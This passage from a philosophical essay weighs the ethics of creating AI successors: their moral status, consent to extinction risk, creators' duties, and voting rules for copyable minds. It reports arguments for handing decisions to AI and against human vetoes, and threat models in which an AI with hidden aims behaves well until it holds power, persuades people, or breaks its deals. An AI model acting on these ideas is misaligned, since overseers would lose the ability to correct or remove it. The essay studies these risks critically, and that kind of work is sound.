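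We may also have to act before we know whether a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel calls such systems debatable persons, and warns that mistakes in either direction would be terrible. If there is a 15% chance that a system is a person, deleting it to save ten dollars a month might be like exposing a human to a 15% risk of death for the same money. But if we give such systems full rights, we may sacrifice real people for the sake of systems that feel nothing.

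Large numbers would make the second mistake more likely. Suppose a firefighter can save either one human or seven robots, each of which has a 15% chance of being a person. If she multiplies, the robots count as 1.05 people, so she leaves the human to die. But if all seven have the same design, probably either all are persons or none are, so there is an 85% chance that she let someone die to save machines that weren't persons. Posthumans don't raise this problem, since nobody would seriously doubt that they were at least persons.

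A robot's appearance wouldn't help the firefighter much in judging whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel observes that people respond to eyes, speech and apparent emotion, which may have little to do with consciousness. A company that wanted the public to make sacrifices for its products could give those products all three.

### Products with owners

Posthumans would probably start out as citizens with human families, friends and debts. The law would already treat them as people, and many would remember being ordinary humans or have relatives who still were. An AI system would start out as someone's product, and Schwitzgebel notes that the law treats machines as property by default. He expects the first AI persons to exist mostly at their creators' command.

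A company that owns its AI system has a harder time claiming that humans should sacrifice their interests for it. If the system has a higher moral status than a person, owning it must be at least as bad as owning a slave, and if it has no moral status, nobody should give up anything for its sake. A company that asks people to make sacrifices for its system while keeping the money the system earns is asking them to make sacrifices for its shareholders. Those who lose out can then complain against the shareholders, who have no higher moral status than anyone else.

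Agar's fear that posthumans might use human bodies for medical research mostly doesn't apply to AI. Machines would have less reason to do this because they wouldn't suffer from Parkinson's disease. But Agar also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will eventually turn all matter and energy into material for thought, including perhaps the matter in our bodies. That danger would be at least as great with machines, which wouldn't need the farmland and clean air that human bodies do.

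Douglas (2015) lists five ways that enhancing some people could harm everyone else. Most of the harms that don't depend on status seem worse with AI systems than with enhanced people.

| Harm | With posthumans | With AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | An army can enhance its soldiers | An army can copy a system that never sleeps |
| Competition | A worker falls behind, but might take the same drug | A worker falls behind something she can't become |
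| Pressure on others | People enhance themselves to keep up | Firms hand decisions to machines to keep up |
| Less reluctance to harm | Posthumans may lose sympathy they once had | A system may never have had any sympathy |
| Weaker moral protection | Possible if posthumans outrank persons | Possible only if the system has moral status and outranks persons |

### Merging with the machines

Humans could try to remove these differences by joining the successors. Gray described experiments in which people used brain implants to move computer cursors and robotic arms, and expected later devices to do much more. But Gray also reported that Nick Bostrom was doubtful, because surgery can cause infections, restoring a lost ability is easier than improving a normal one, and extra chips may help very little if the brain's processing speed is limited.

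A slow brain would be a particular problem in a partnership with AI. In Dean Ball's example of an automated company, human managers lose control because they slow everything down. A human brain wired to a successor might slow it down in the same way, and competition would then favor systems without a human brain.

*Weak transhumanism* favors reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate steps. Moving gradually might help people keep their identity and values, but AI successors that improved much faster would surpass them before they reached that point.

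The value of an offer to merge is also hard to judge. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* repeats Bostrom's suggestion that we try to imagine a being as far above us in cognitive sophistication as we are above beetles. The paper argues that we can't, and that we also can't imagine losing our bodies or becoming continuous with other minds. If so, nobody could tell beforehand whether merging would compensate them for what they had lost. Someone who preferred to keep her own mind would still be a mere person with the same complaint.

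### Surviving as an AI

Uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer, so she might become an AI herself. Whether she would survive depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On one influential view, the answer is psychological continuity, a strong enough chain of connections between her beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states.

Erler points out in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that psychological continuity doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which humans don't have anyway. If we can define beliefs and memories entirely by what they do, a computer might have them without any experiences. A person could then survive as an unconscious AI. Her survival might even be good for her, if achievement, knowledge and friendship can benefit someone who feels nothing.

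Erler considers this conceivable but isn't fully persuaded by the assumptions. If people could instead survive as conscious AI systems, he would call the extinction of the species "benign". The complaint about early death would no longer apply to anyone who made the transition, but people who valued the species or their own bodies could still object.

This would help only people whose own minds were carried over. A system that learned from the writing of millions of people would have no strong chain of memories and intentions linking it to any one of them, so nobody would survive as that system.

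Even an accurate upload might not help the person whose mind it copied. If the scan leaves her alive, she and the upload can lead separate lives, and she may grow old under the successors' rule while the upload prospers. If the scan kills her, she has to trust a disputed theory of identity on which she will wake up as the upload. And if successors were post-persons, an uploaded human would still be a mere person, because moving a mind to a computer doesn't by itself improve its reasoning.

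## Can existing people consent to the risk?

Even people who refused to merge with a machine would have to live in a world with successor systems. If such a system might kill or subjugate everyone, whoever launches it exposes other people to that danger, whether or not those people agree. They may have a complaint even if the harm never happens.

### A gun that doesn't go off

In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith describes a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Smith thinks the man has still violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of fun could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him for it.

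The sleeper's loss is harder to identify. In a 2012 article, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy, much as a trap in a field takes away a place where she could have walked safely, even if she never goes there. A reviewer of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal, objects that she gets all her options back once the danger has passed.

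A simpler explanation is that the man gambled with the sleeper's life for no good reason, and the empty chamber doesn't change that. If a company launched a successor with a one in six chance of killing everyone, people could make the same complaint against its directors, even if the successor turned out to be kind and made everyone rich. They could also object to a gamble with their self-government, because the directors would have made the kind of decision that people wanted to keep for themselves.

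### Why nobody can ask everyone

If every risk wronged the people exposed to it, hardly anything would be permissible. In Smith's example, a man's neighbour has no right to stop him from making toast, even though it creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills the neighbour.

One solution is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, perhaps one in 500,000, but this has two problems. If the gunman first picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, the risk falls below the threshold, yet what he does still seems outrageous. A threshold also gives odd results when someone spreads a risk over many people. If a factory owner dumps poison in a river and gives each of a million people downstream an independent one in a million chance of injury, each person's risk is below the threshold, but the chance that he injures at least one of them is about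 63%.

The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbour's rights, but thinks a good enough reason can justify it. Smith replies that a right would be worth very little if a wish for toast could outweigh it. He instead distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, a loaded revolver firing needs no special explanation, but a toaster that kills the neighbours has usually malfunctioned. Holm is more pessimistic, and concludes in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

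The exact threshold matters less for successor systems. A 1% chance of killing everyone is 5,000 times higher than one in 500,000, and it would hardly be abnormal for a system whose aims nobody understood to turn on people. But people who want successors have much better reasons than people who want toast, since successors might cure fatal diseases.

### Actual, majority and hypothetical consent

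*Risk Ethics* notes that the obvious way to apply a social contract theory to risk is to require consent from everyone involved. For successors, that would mean about eight billion people, including babies and people in comas, and a single refusal would stop the project. Actual consent to not building successors would also be impossible to get. A woman with terminal cancer might refuse to let the world wait for a cure, and if she had a veto too, neither option would be permitted.

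Majority consent is more practical. Voters already accept risks on behalf of people who disagree with them, for example when they elect a government that raises the speed limit. The losing side can campaign to lower the limit again, but nobody could reverse an extinction, and possibly nobody could reverse a transfer of power. A national majority also has no authority over foreigners. If 60% of American voters approved of a launch that endangered everyone, people in India would have had no say.

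Letting a majority block a launch seems easier to justify than letting it approve one, because a ban takes away a company's freedom to build something, while a launch could kill other people. Barnett (2026) would disagree. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he favors a presumption of liberty on the ground that freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty. But that is a weak argument for a freedom to risk other people's lives. His stronger argument is that people would also die under a ban, while waiting for the technology.

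Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thought clearly. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who has left no instructions. They may not rely on it when the patient is awake and can answer for herself. Most of the people whom AI successors would affect can also answer for themselves, so hypothetical consent could at best substitute for actual consent from babies and others who can't be asked.

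It would be hard for people to give informed consent to this risk. A patient can agree to an operation with a 2% death rate because surgeons have performed it thousands of times and know how often patients die. Nobody has launched a successor before, and experts' estimates of the risk range from negligible to near-certain death.

### An operation on eight billion patients

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only people who already exist.

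In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If everyone's annual risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Suppose an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability *x*. It would still raise life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

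These limits concern an average, and Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years would therefore also pass the test, though few people would call it a successful operation. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such risks. He also considers more complicated models in which waiting makes AI safer, and says none of them settles what policy to adopt.

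The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation for herself, and nobody else dies if it fails. Creating a more capable AI successor would be like performing one operation on everybody, including millions of healthy children.

### What a year's delay would cost

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Rounded to 60 million out of 8 billion, that is 0.75% of humanity. If AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it launched, 60 million people would die because of a one-year delay. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points would save 60 million lives on average, so a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by that much to save as many lives as it loses. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points.

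Barnett's judgments fit this arithmetic. He thinks a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten points, but a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile for a single point. (He says that nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million, which leads to the same verdict.)

Barnett wants to speed up AI because he believes the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that cars, planes and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good argument about failures that people survive, but nobody would be left to learn from a successor that killed everyone.

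Bostrom's own model makes delay look more expensive. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ people's annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the answer is about eight months.

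But Bostrom's advice to wait only a few months in this case comes largely from a simplified assumption about death rates. He gets his average of 40 remaining years by assuming that one person in 40 dies every year, regardless of age, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

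### What the arithmetic leaves out

AI would probably not prevent every death at once. New treatments need clinical trials, and then years to reach most of the world. If AI prevented a quarter of deaths, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.75 to about 0.19 points. Governments might also get some of the benefit without building successors. One reader suggested to Barnett speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down the more dangerous general systems. Barnett replied that medicine also depends on factories and supply chains, and that general systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

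The calculation also counts each death equally, however many years the person loses. That makes sense if everyone who is alive at the launch can expect another 1,400 years. But suppose AI cured diseases without stopping ageing and gave the people it saved ten more years each. Someone killed by AI would lose about 40 years on average, so the break-even point would again be about 0.19 points.

The calculation does not include future people. If their lives count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a long delay. Barnett objects that an AI civilisation might replace humanity, so the future would not be empty. Neither this reply nor Shiller's argument for replacement will satisfy people who want their grandchildren to have descendants.

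The arithmetic also treats killing someone as equivalent to failing to save her, though most people see a difference between the two. A government that delays a medicine for a year of safety tests may be responsible for some of the deaths that follow, but few people would say it killed those patients.

The timing of a launch affects people differently. Delay is worst for the old and the ill, who may not live to see a later launch, while an early launch exposes the young to a risk they could have reduced by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier date, because people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. His argument depends on these people receiving the resulting treatments, and the poor often don't get the treatments that exist today.

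Giving priority to the worst off could favor the old or the young, depending on how length of life affects who counts as worst off. If people are badly off when they have few years left, the old get priority. If seventy years are enough for anyone, priority goes to the young, who might not reach seventy if the launch went wrong. Bostrom rejects this second view. He suggests that people may hold it because old age now brings pain and loneliness, and that AI might restore old people's health. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

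These claims are about what would benefit people, which may differ from what they want. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and so should be readier than most to accept an early launch. But in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent under present conditions, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom himself notes that old people may prefer a slower pace for their grandchildren's sake. No one could infer a person's consent from their age and health.

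### Whose objection is strongest?

Contractualists compare individual complaints, so they can't settle the conflict by counting lives. They also disagree about when to make the comparison.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the disagreement with a case about air travel. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. On the *ex ante* view, people judge the policy by their prospects beforehand. Each person on the ground faces only a tiny risk, so their objection to air travel is weaker than the passengers' objection to a ban, and air travel is permissible. On the *ex post* view, people judge the policy by its expected outcome. About ten people will be severely injured, and any one of them has a stronger objection than a passenger who would have to take the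 train, so air travel is wrong.

Each view has a well-known drawback. The *ex post* view seems to forbid many ordinary activities, although *The Luckless and the Doomed. Contractualism on Justified Risk-Imposition* (2018) defends it as a viable option. Fried points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that the *ex ante* view can allow small benefits for many people to justify a risk of serious harm to one. Contractualists wanted to rule out that kind of trade.

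Both views give a surprising answer if a company can choose between launching a successor now, with a 10% risk of killing everyone, and launching it in ten years, with a 2% risk. The table shows each person's chance of being alive after the launch.

| Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who will die within a year | 90% | 0% |
| Healthy 30-year-old with a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years | 90% | 97% |

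The patient loses 90 points if the company waits, and the 30-year-old loses 7 if it doesn't. On the *ex ante* view, the patient has by far the stronger objection, however many healthy people there are. She would have the stronger objection as long as the risk of launching now was below about 50%, so one dying person could justify risking eight billion lives.

The *ex post* view might not help the healthy either. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer it, and accepts that smaller chances might be discounted. If a successor would kill either everybody or nobody, there is a 90% chance that it will harm no one, so the objection to it could be discounted while the patient's death counted in full. An *ex post* contractualist could therefore allow the launch but ban air travel, because the debris will almost certainly hit someone.

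The patient's claim is serious, but it shouldn't justify risking other people's lives without their consent. Suppose someone offered a dying man a cure on condition that he played Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbours. He couldn't defend himself by saying that he had more to lose than any of them. He has a claim to their help, perhaps to a good deal of it, but he has no right to risk their lives.

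Endörfer mentions a distinction that would let contractualists say this. People can object to a principle because of the burdens it would place on them, or because of the kind of conduct it would permit, whatever the consequences. A principle that let a company risk everyone's life whenever some people stood to gain enough would be open to the second kind of objection.

Some risks can be justified without everyone's consent. Ambulances speed through towns without asking each pedestrian for permission, even though they occasionally hit someone. The risk is very small, everyone may need an ambulance some day, and the drivers follow public rules that voters can change. A successor launch that met all these conditions might be justifiable too. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone fails the first condition, and if a company decided on it privately, it would also fail the last.

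Bostrom suggests developing advanced AI quickly until it is ready, then pausing for a few months or years while researchers test it. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause on its own, because a government ban might become permanent or push the work into military programs. Those dangers are real, but if the company alone decides when the tests are good enough, the public has no more say than it would have without a pause.

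### What the public has said

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced technology, published the Superintelligence Statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

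The signatories could refuse only for themselves, and not signing did not mean agreeing to anything. The statement's second condition is more useful because it makes public support a requirement separate from safety. Under that condition, a company that had proved its system safe would still need public support.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

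This is good evidence that most Americans had not consented to a risky launch. It is weaker evidence of a lasting refusal, because the 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. The institute also takes a position on the subject, and people may answer differently if they are told that a sick relative could die because of the wait. A poll in many countries that presented the risk together with the harm from delay would give better evidence of what people would accept.

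Even then, a poll could not authorise anyone to go ahead. People who answer a poll are giving an opinion, and they don't expect it to bind their neighbours. Using a chatbot is an even poorer sign of consent, since someone who asks it to correct her spelling has not agreed to let its successors govern her.

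## What would creators owe humans if they went ahead?

The creators of a successor would owe something to the people who had to live with it, whether a company launched it without asking anyone or a government won proper approval first. The complaints that existing people could raise suggest five duties: to keep people alive, to guarantee them enough to live on, to give them a share of the gains beyond that, to leave them a government they can remove, and to let them go on living ordinary human lives.

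### What each duty would require

Creators would owe humans security of life before anything else. Before a launch, people outside the company would have to be able to check the evidence that the system won't kill or sterilise anyone. The creators would also have to protect what human bodies need, such as clean air and farmland, because a successor with no use for these could ruin them without being hostile to anyone.

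A material floor would give everyone enough to live on, whether or not anyone still wanted their labor. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would pay every human $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. They calculate that this would require 50 to 75 times the world output of 2017. A basic income today would take a much larger share of output and buy much less, so the case for one should get stronger as successors make the world richer.

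The duty to share gains above the floor has a different basis. Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from superintelligence, so they think fairness entitles her to part of the benefit. This is a good argument for giving her something, but it doesn't make the risk permissible or settle how much she should get. The humans in option S have 12 each when they could have had 40 in option F. They want a fair division of what the successors produce, which may give them far more than compensation for the risk would.

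Self-government requires that people together can still dismiss whoever governs them. Bostrom and colleagues argue for spreading power widely because most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. That supports letting people run their own affairs. But people can choose their own jobs and meals under laws they can't change even together, so the argument doesn't fully answer the complaint about an authority nobody can contest.

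An ordinary human life would include the freedom to have children, to work at things that machines do better, and to refuse to merge with a machine. Permission alone might not be enough, since a farmer with $40,000 a year can't go on farming if a data center offers twenty times what she can pay for water. The creators might owe some people land and water as well as money.

### A small share of a very large fortune

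Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would think the third option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might think it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy so large that 0.01% of it would be an immense fortune. Each side therefore has a reason to accept this split in advance instead of gambling on getting everything. It would also suit someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right.

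Giving humans 0.01% of world output could be disastrous if the creators did it too early. In 2017, that share would have been about a dollar a year for each person. The economy would have to be about 37,500 times as large for the same share to pay everyone $40,000. Shulman and Bostrom have wealth on that scale in mind, but people would need enough to live on before the economy grew that much. So the creators would have to guarantee everyone a fixed amount first and divide only the remainder by percentage.

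With a floor in place, the split would address the complaint about poverty very well. Bostrom and colleagues call a similar aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. If a state is rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, it may not matter much whether it gives 0.1% or 10%, but it matters enormously that it gives something.

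Someone who thinks she owns a fair share of the resources that successors run on could still object to receiving a ten-thousandth, even if it made her very comfortable. Under Hong's formula with a logarithm, humans would get half. The split also leaves open who governs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal votes, their majority would control both the payments to humans and property law.

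They also want creators to choose carefully which minds to make. They would give high priority to preventing lives of superhuman misery, even if humans have to give something up. To limit how many minds are created, they suggest that a state could require would-be creators to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of their creations. Choosing carefully may also be the easiest way to protect humans, because creators can decline to make a being that would later have a strong claim to everything humans own.

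### Keeping the solar system

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. It also argues that these systems should keep revising their values in response to moral arguments, since freezing today's values could make today's mistakes permanent. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

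The essay sets demanding conditions for this handoff. People would need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims. The systems would have to be very good at philosophy, have stable preferences that changed only for good reasons, and succeed at smaller tasks first, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the objection that handing control to digital minds would disenfranchise humans. Digital minds could vastly outnumber us, so keeping humans in charge might disenfranchise many more beings. The quality of decisions may also matter more than who makes them, and Bentham's Bulldog notes that few people object to barring children from voting. Finally, handing off control could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say.

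A contractualist would reject the appeal to numbers, and minds that don't exist have no complaint about lacking votes. The reply about disenfranchisement is much stronger once they exist, because a human who claims a right to self-government can hardly deny it to other persons.

The essay also proposes a compromise in which humans would have full control over the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI systems would decide what happened in the rest of the universe. This would be generous, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so humans could have up to about two billion times the energy that reaches us now. Everyone could have a comfortable minimum standard of living and a large share of the gains, and people could keep as many old-fashioned farms as they liked. Most people would probably not mind giving up other galaxies, since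 few have plans for them.

It is less clear that humans would really govern the solar system. Bentham's Bulldog opposes giving humans a veto over AI decisions, arguing that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make him play worse. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while people who veto a plan for their own planet may disagree about its aim. A patient is also allowed to refuse an operation even if her surgeon knows far more than she does.

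The essay's main example of human moral error also comes from Earth. It argues that people ignore the suffering of wild animals, and probably still would if a superintelligent AI told them it mattered. Bentham's Bulldog would accept such errors in our neighbourhood for the sake of the deal. The AI systems might not accept them, and would have a serious moral reason to break the deal if they thought humans were tolerating suffering on an enormous scale.

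### What a promise is worth

Humans would make such a deal while they were the stronger party, but would need its protection after they had become the weaker one. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the land back. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this difficulty. They think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but much harder to stop one from mistreating the other later.

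Creators could at least make binding agreements with other humans. Nobody yet knows which company or country will build the first successor, so each has a reason to agree now that the winner will share power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such agreements are feasible only before AI starts to drive very rapid progress, because afterwards the winner would have much less reason to sign. A court could enforce such an agreement against a company, but not against a successor more powerful than the court.

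**Values built in beforehand.** Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives, want to preserve human rights, and will design later generations to want the same. Values might last much longer in machines than in people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, describes a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal system and replaces its workforce with fresh copies forever. But a dictator could use the same technique, and any mistake in the snapshot would also last forever.

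Permanent values are hard to combine with Bentham's Bulldog's proposal. A system that is willing to revise any of its values might revise its commitment to humans. This isn't inevitable, since an honest person can change her mind about religion and politics and still repay her debts. But the creators would need a successor that treated a promise as a reason to act even when breaking it would do more good, because one that only maximised total welfare would always find a better use for the humans' 0.01%.

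**Property and legal rights.** Successors might respect human property if they relied on the same laws to deal with one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that digital minds with rights would have less reason to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly, but warns that those rights would also give them more power to start with.

Successors could also take property legally, by voting for higher taxes or by persuading people to give it away. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the human had an AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the transaction. But that AI would also have to be trustworthy, which is the original problem. A simpler protection would be to make certain rights, such as a basic income and the vote, impossible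 to sign away.

**Staged or reversible transfer.** Bentham's Bulldog would give AI systems more authority as the evidence for trusting them improved, and would ideally let humans take it back through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Transferring authority in stages is sensible because people can survive small mistakes and learn from them. But a successor that intended to betray humans would do best to behave well until the last stage.

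Humans might also keep the legal right to take power back after losing the ability to do so. After fifty years of AI administration, few humans might know how to run a court or a power grid. The essay says a handoff would eventually require giving AI systems control of the legal system, so they would also administer the process for their own removal. A better safeguard might be for their authority to lapse every few years unless human voters renewed it, and for humans to keep running some essential services.

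Bentham's Bulldog asks why starting with humans in power and perhaps moving to AI later should be safer than the reverse, given that humans have preserved harmful institutions for centuries. This is a fair point about humans, but people can hand power to a more capable party whenever they choose, and once they do, they may never be able to take it back.

Machines could also enforce agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", which could hold two parties to a deal indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. But a bot strong enough to restrain a successor would be another very powerful system that humans had to trust.

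None of these safeguards would work against a successor that was stronger than humans and didn't care about justice. The creators therefore couldn't meet their obligations just by making a generous promise. They would need good evidence that the successor itself would keep fair terms, and they should not create it until they had that evidence.

### Successors who want to serve

Creators could get that assurance by designing a successor that wanted above all to serve humans. This might wrong the successor if it were a person, but might be unobjectionable otherwise.

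In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen defends creating artificial people who enjoy our chores. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person to almost any specification. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems no worse than existing fertility treatments. Making someone who loves mathematics also seems acceptable, since parents try hard to encourage such tastes. The machine could also make someone whose greatest pleasure is helping others. Evolution might one day produce such a person, and it would not be wrong to give birth to them. If the machine made an exact duplicate of that person, Petersen sees no reason to think the duplicate would be less free or that making it would be wrong.

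He adds that a person with built-in desires can still reflect on them and refuse to act on them, as Gandhi did when he fasted. The same could be true of a robot that craved clean laundry as much as we crave food.

The argument is good evidence that a person can be free wherever her desires came from. But two people can be in the same position even though only one has been wronged. If a storm blows a tree across a man's drive, he is unlucky, but if his neighbour fells the tree to keep him at home, the neighbour wrongs him. Unlike evolution, which has no purpose, a company that designs a servant arranges somebody's whole life for its own benefit.

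Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Pruss (2026) objects to making any digital person. He argues that people make artifacts to serve their own purposes and have no right to impose a purpose on another person, even that of living freely. This seems too strong, because it is hard to see what is wrong with wanting someone to live freely. His other objection, that a designer chooses a digital person's most basic purposes, is more persuasive against making servants.

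In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to the servant's character rather than its origin. His example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel, who ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service to a girl. She would gladly have died to make the girl's life slightly better. Schwitzgebel thinks that building someone like Klara would be an atrocity, although a pleasant one, because she can't appreciate that she matters as much as the girl does. He argues that it would be odd if we had to recognise the worth of every person except ourselves.

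Petersen compares robot servants to employees who like their work. Schwitzgebel responds with the example of a man he knows who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s and enjoys it. A robot could choose that life and still have self-respect, but it would leave if conditions became bad enough, it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it, and it might refuse to die to save a stranger's hand. Such a robot would not be "safe" in Schwitzgebel's sense, because humans couldn't rely on it never to act against their interests.

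He admits that this won't persuade a classical utilitarian, who might approve of a world full of delighted slaves. Their delight would also be hard to verify. Bradley and Saad note that a company has an incentive to prevent its AI from appearing to suffer, which it could do without preventing the suffering.

Schwitzgebel would allow an exception if creating one safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity. A successor with self-respect could be dangerous, but a company couldn't claim the exception on those grounds if it could avoid the danger by building nothing, or by building a system that wasn't a person.

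Servile successors might not protect the public well. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained language models on different sets of written principles. Some principles encouraged traits that would help a model flourish if it had welfare, and others aimed to reduce the danger to humanity. The experiments found a substantial trade-off between flourishing and safety, although the result depends on how the researchers defined and measured each. Making models subordinate to human authority also made them easier to misuse. An obedient successor could be very useful to a dictator, and everyone else would then live under an authority they couldn't contest.

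Instead of making their successors servile, creators could build them to keep fair terms. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving digital minds a "light touch" preference for respecting human interests, which would leave them free to live their own lives. They note that programmers have to choose some preferences for a digital mind, whereas parents can leave their child's to nature. Schwitzgebel's objection has little force here, because someone can respect other people's property without thinking less of herself. But the terms would have to be fair to the successors as well. In option P, where each human has 20 and each successor has 2, a successor with self-respect would have good reason to rebel.

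### Votes for a mind that can copy itself

If successors are persons, fairness seems to require giving them votes. Bostrom and colleagues describe three options for a democracy in which persons can copy themselves: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who can afford enough copies buy an election.

One alternative to giving every copy a full vote is inherited voting, in which people who have votes now would share them with any children, copies or other voters they created. Another is speed-weighted voting, an idea from Robin Hanson, in which minds that ran on faster computers would have more votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a simpler rule, that copies share the vote of the mind they were copied from.

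Suppose ten of the 100 humans in the invented example made all 1,000 successors, and each successor thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human. Each successor then makes nine copies of itself on the same computer, so it and its copies each run at a tenth of its original speed.

| Voting rule | Humans' share of votes before copying | Humans' share after copying |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every individual | 9% | 1% |
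| One vote for every original, shared with its copies | 9% | 9% |
| Votes inherited from the human makers | 90% | 90% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Making copies share the original's vote removes the incentive to copy oneself before an election, but humans would be a small minority even before any copying. Weighting votes by how fast each voter thinks also removes the advantage of making slow, cheap copies, but it gives humans almost no say because they can't make their brains run faster.

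Inherited voting keeps the humans in control by giving each successor about a hundredth of an ordinary human's vote. The successors could reasonably complain about this, since they didn't choose their makers. Some human children could make the same complaint if families divided their votes equally, because each member of a two-parent family would have two thirds of a vote if there were one child but only two sevenths if there were five.

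Creators could also let each group govern its own affairs and require a majority in each for decisions that affect everyone. Swiss constitutional amendments similarly need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The 100 humans could then block a change to their basic income but couldn't run the successors' lives. Each successor would have less influence over joint decisions than each human, but that seems a smaller burden than leaving the humans with no effective say. The groups might often deadlock, though, and the arrangement would last only as long as the successors respected it.

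Bentham's Bulldog argues that in a world with very large numbers of digital minds, humans could prevent a handoff only by disenfranchising them. But the creators decide how many to make. Suppose they made ten successors instead of 1,000 in a population of 100 humans, and copies had to share their original's vote. Every original, human or AI, could then have one vote, and humans would still have 91% of the votes.
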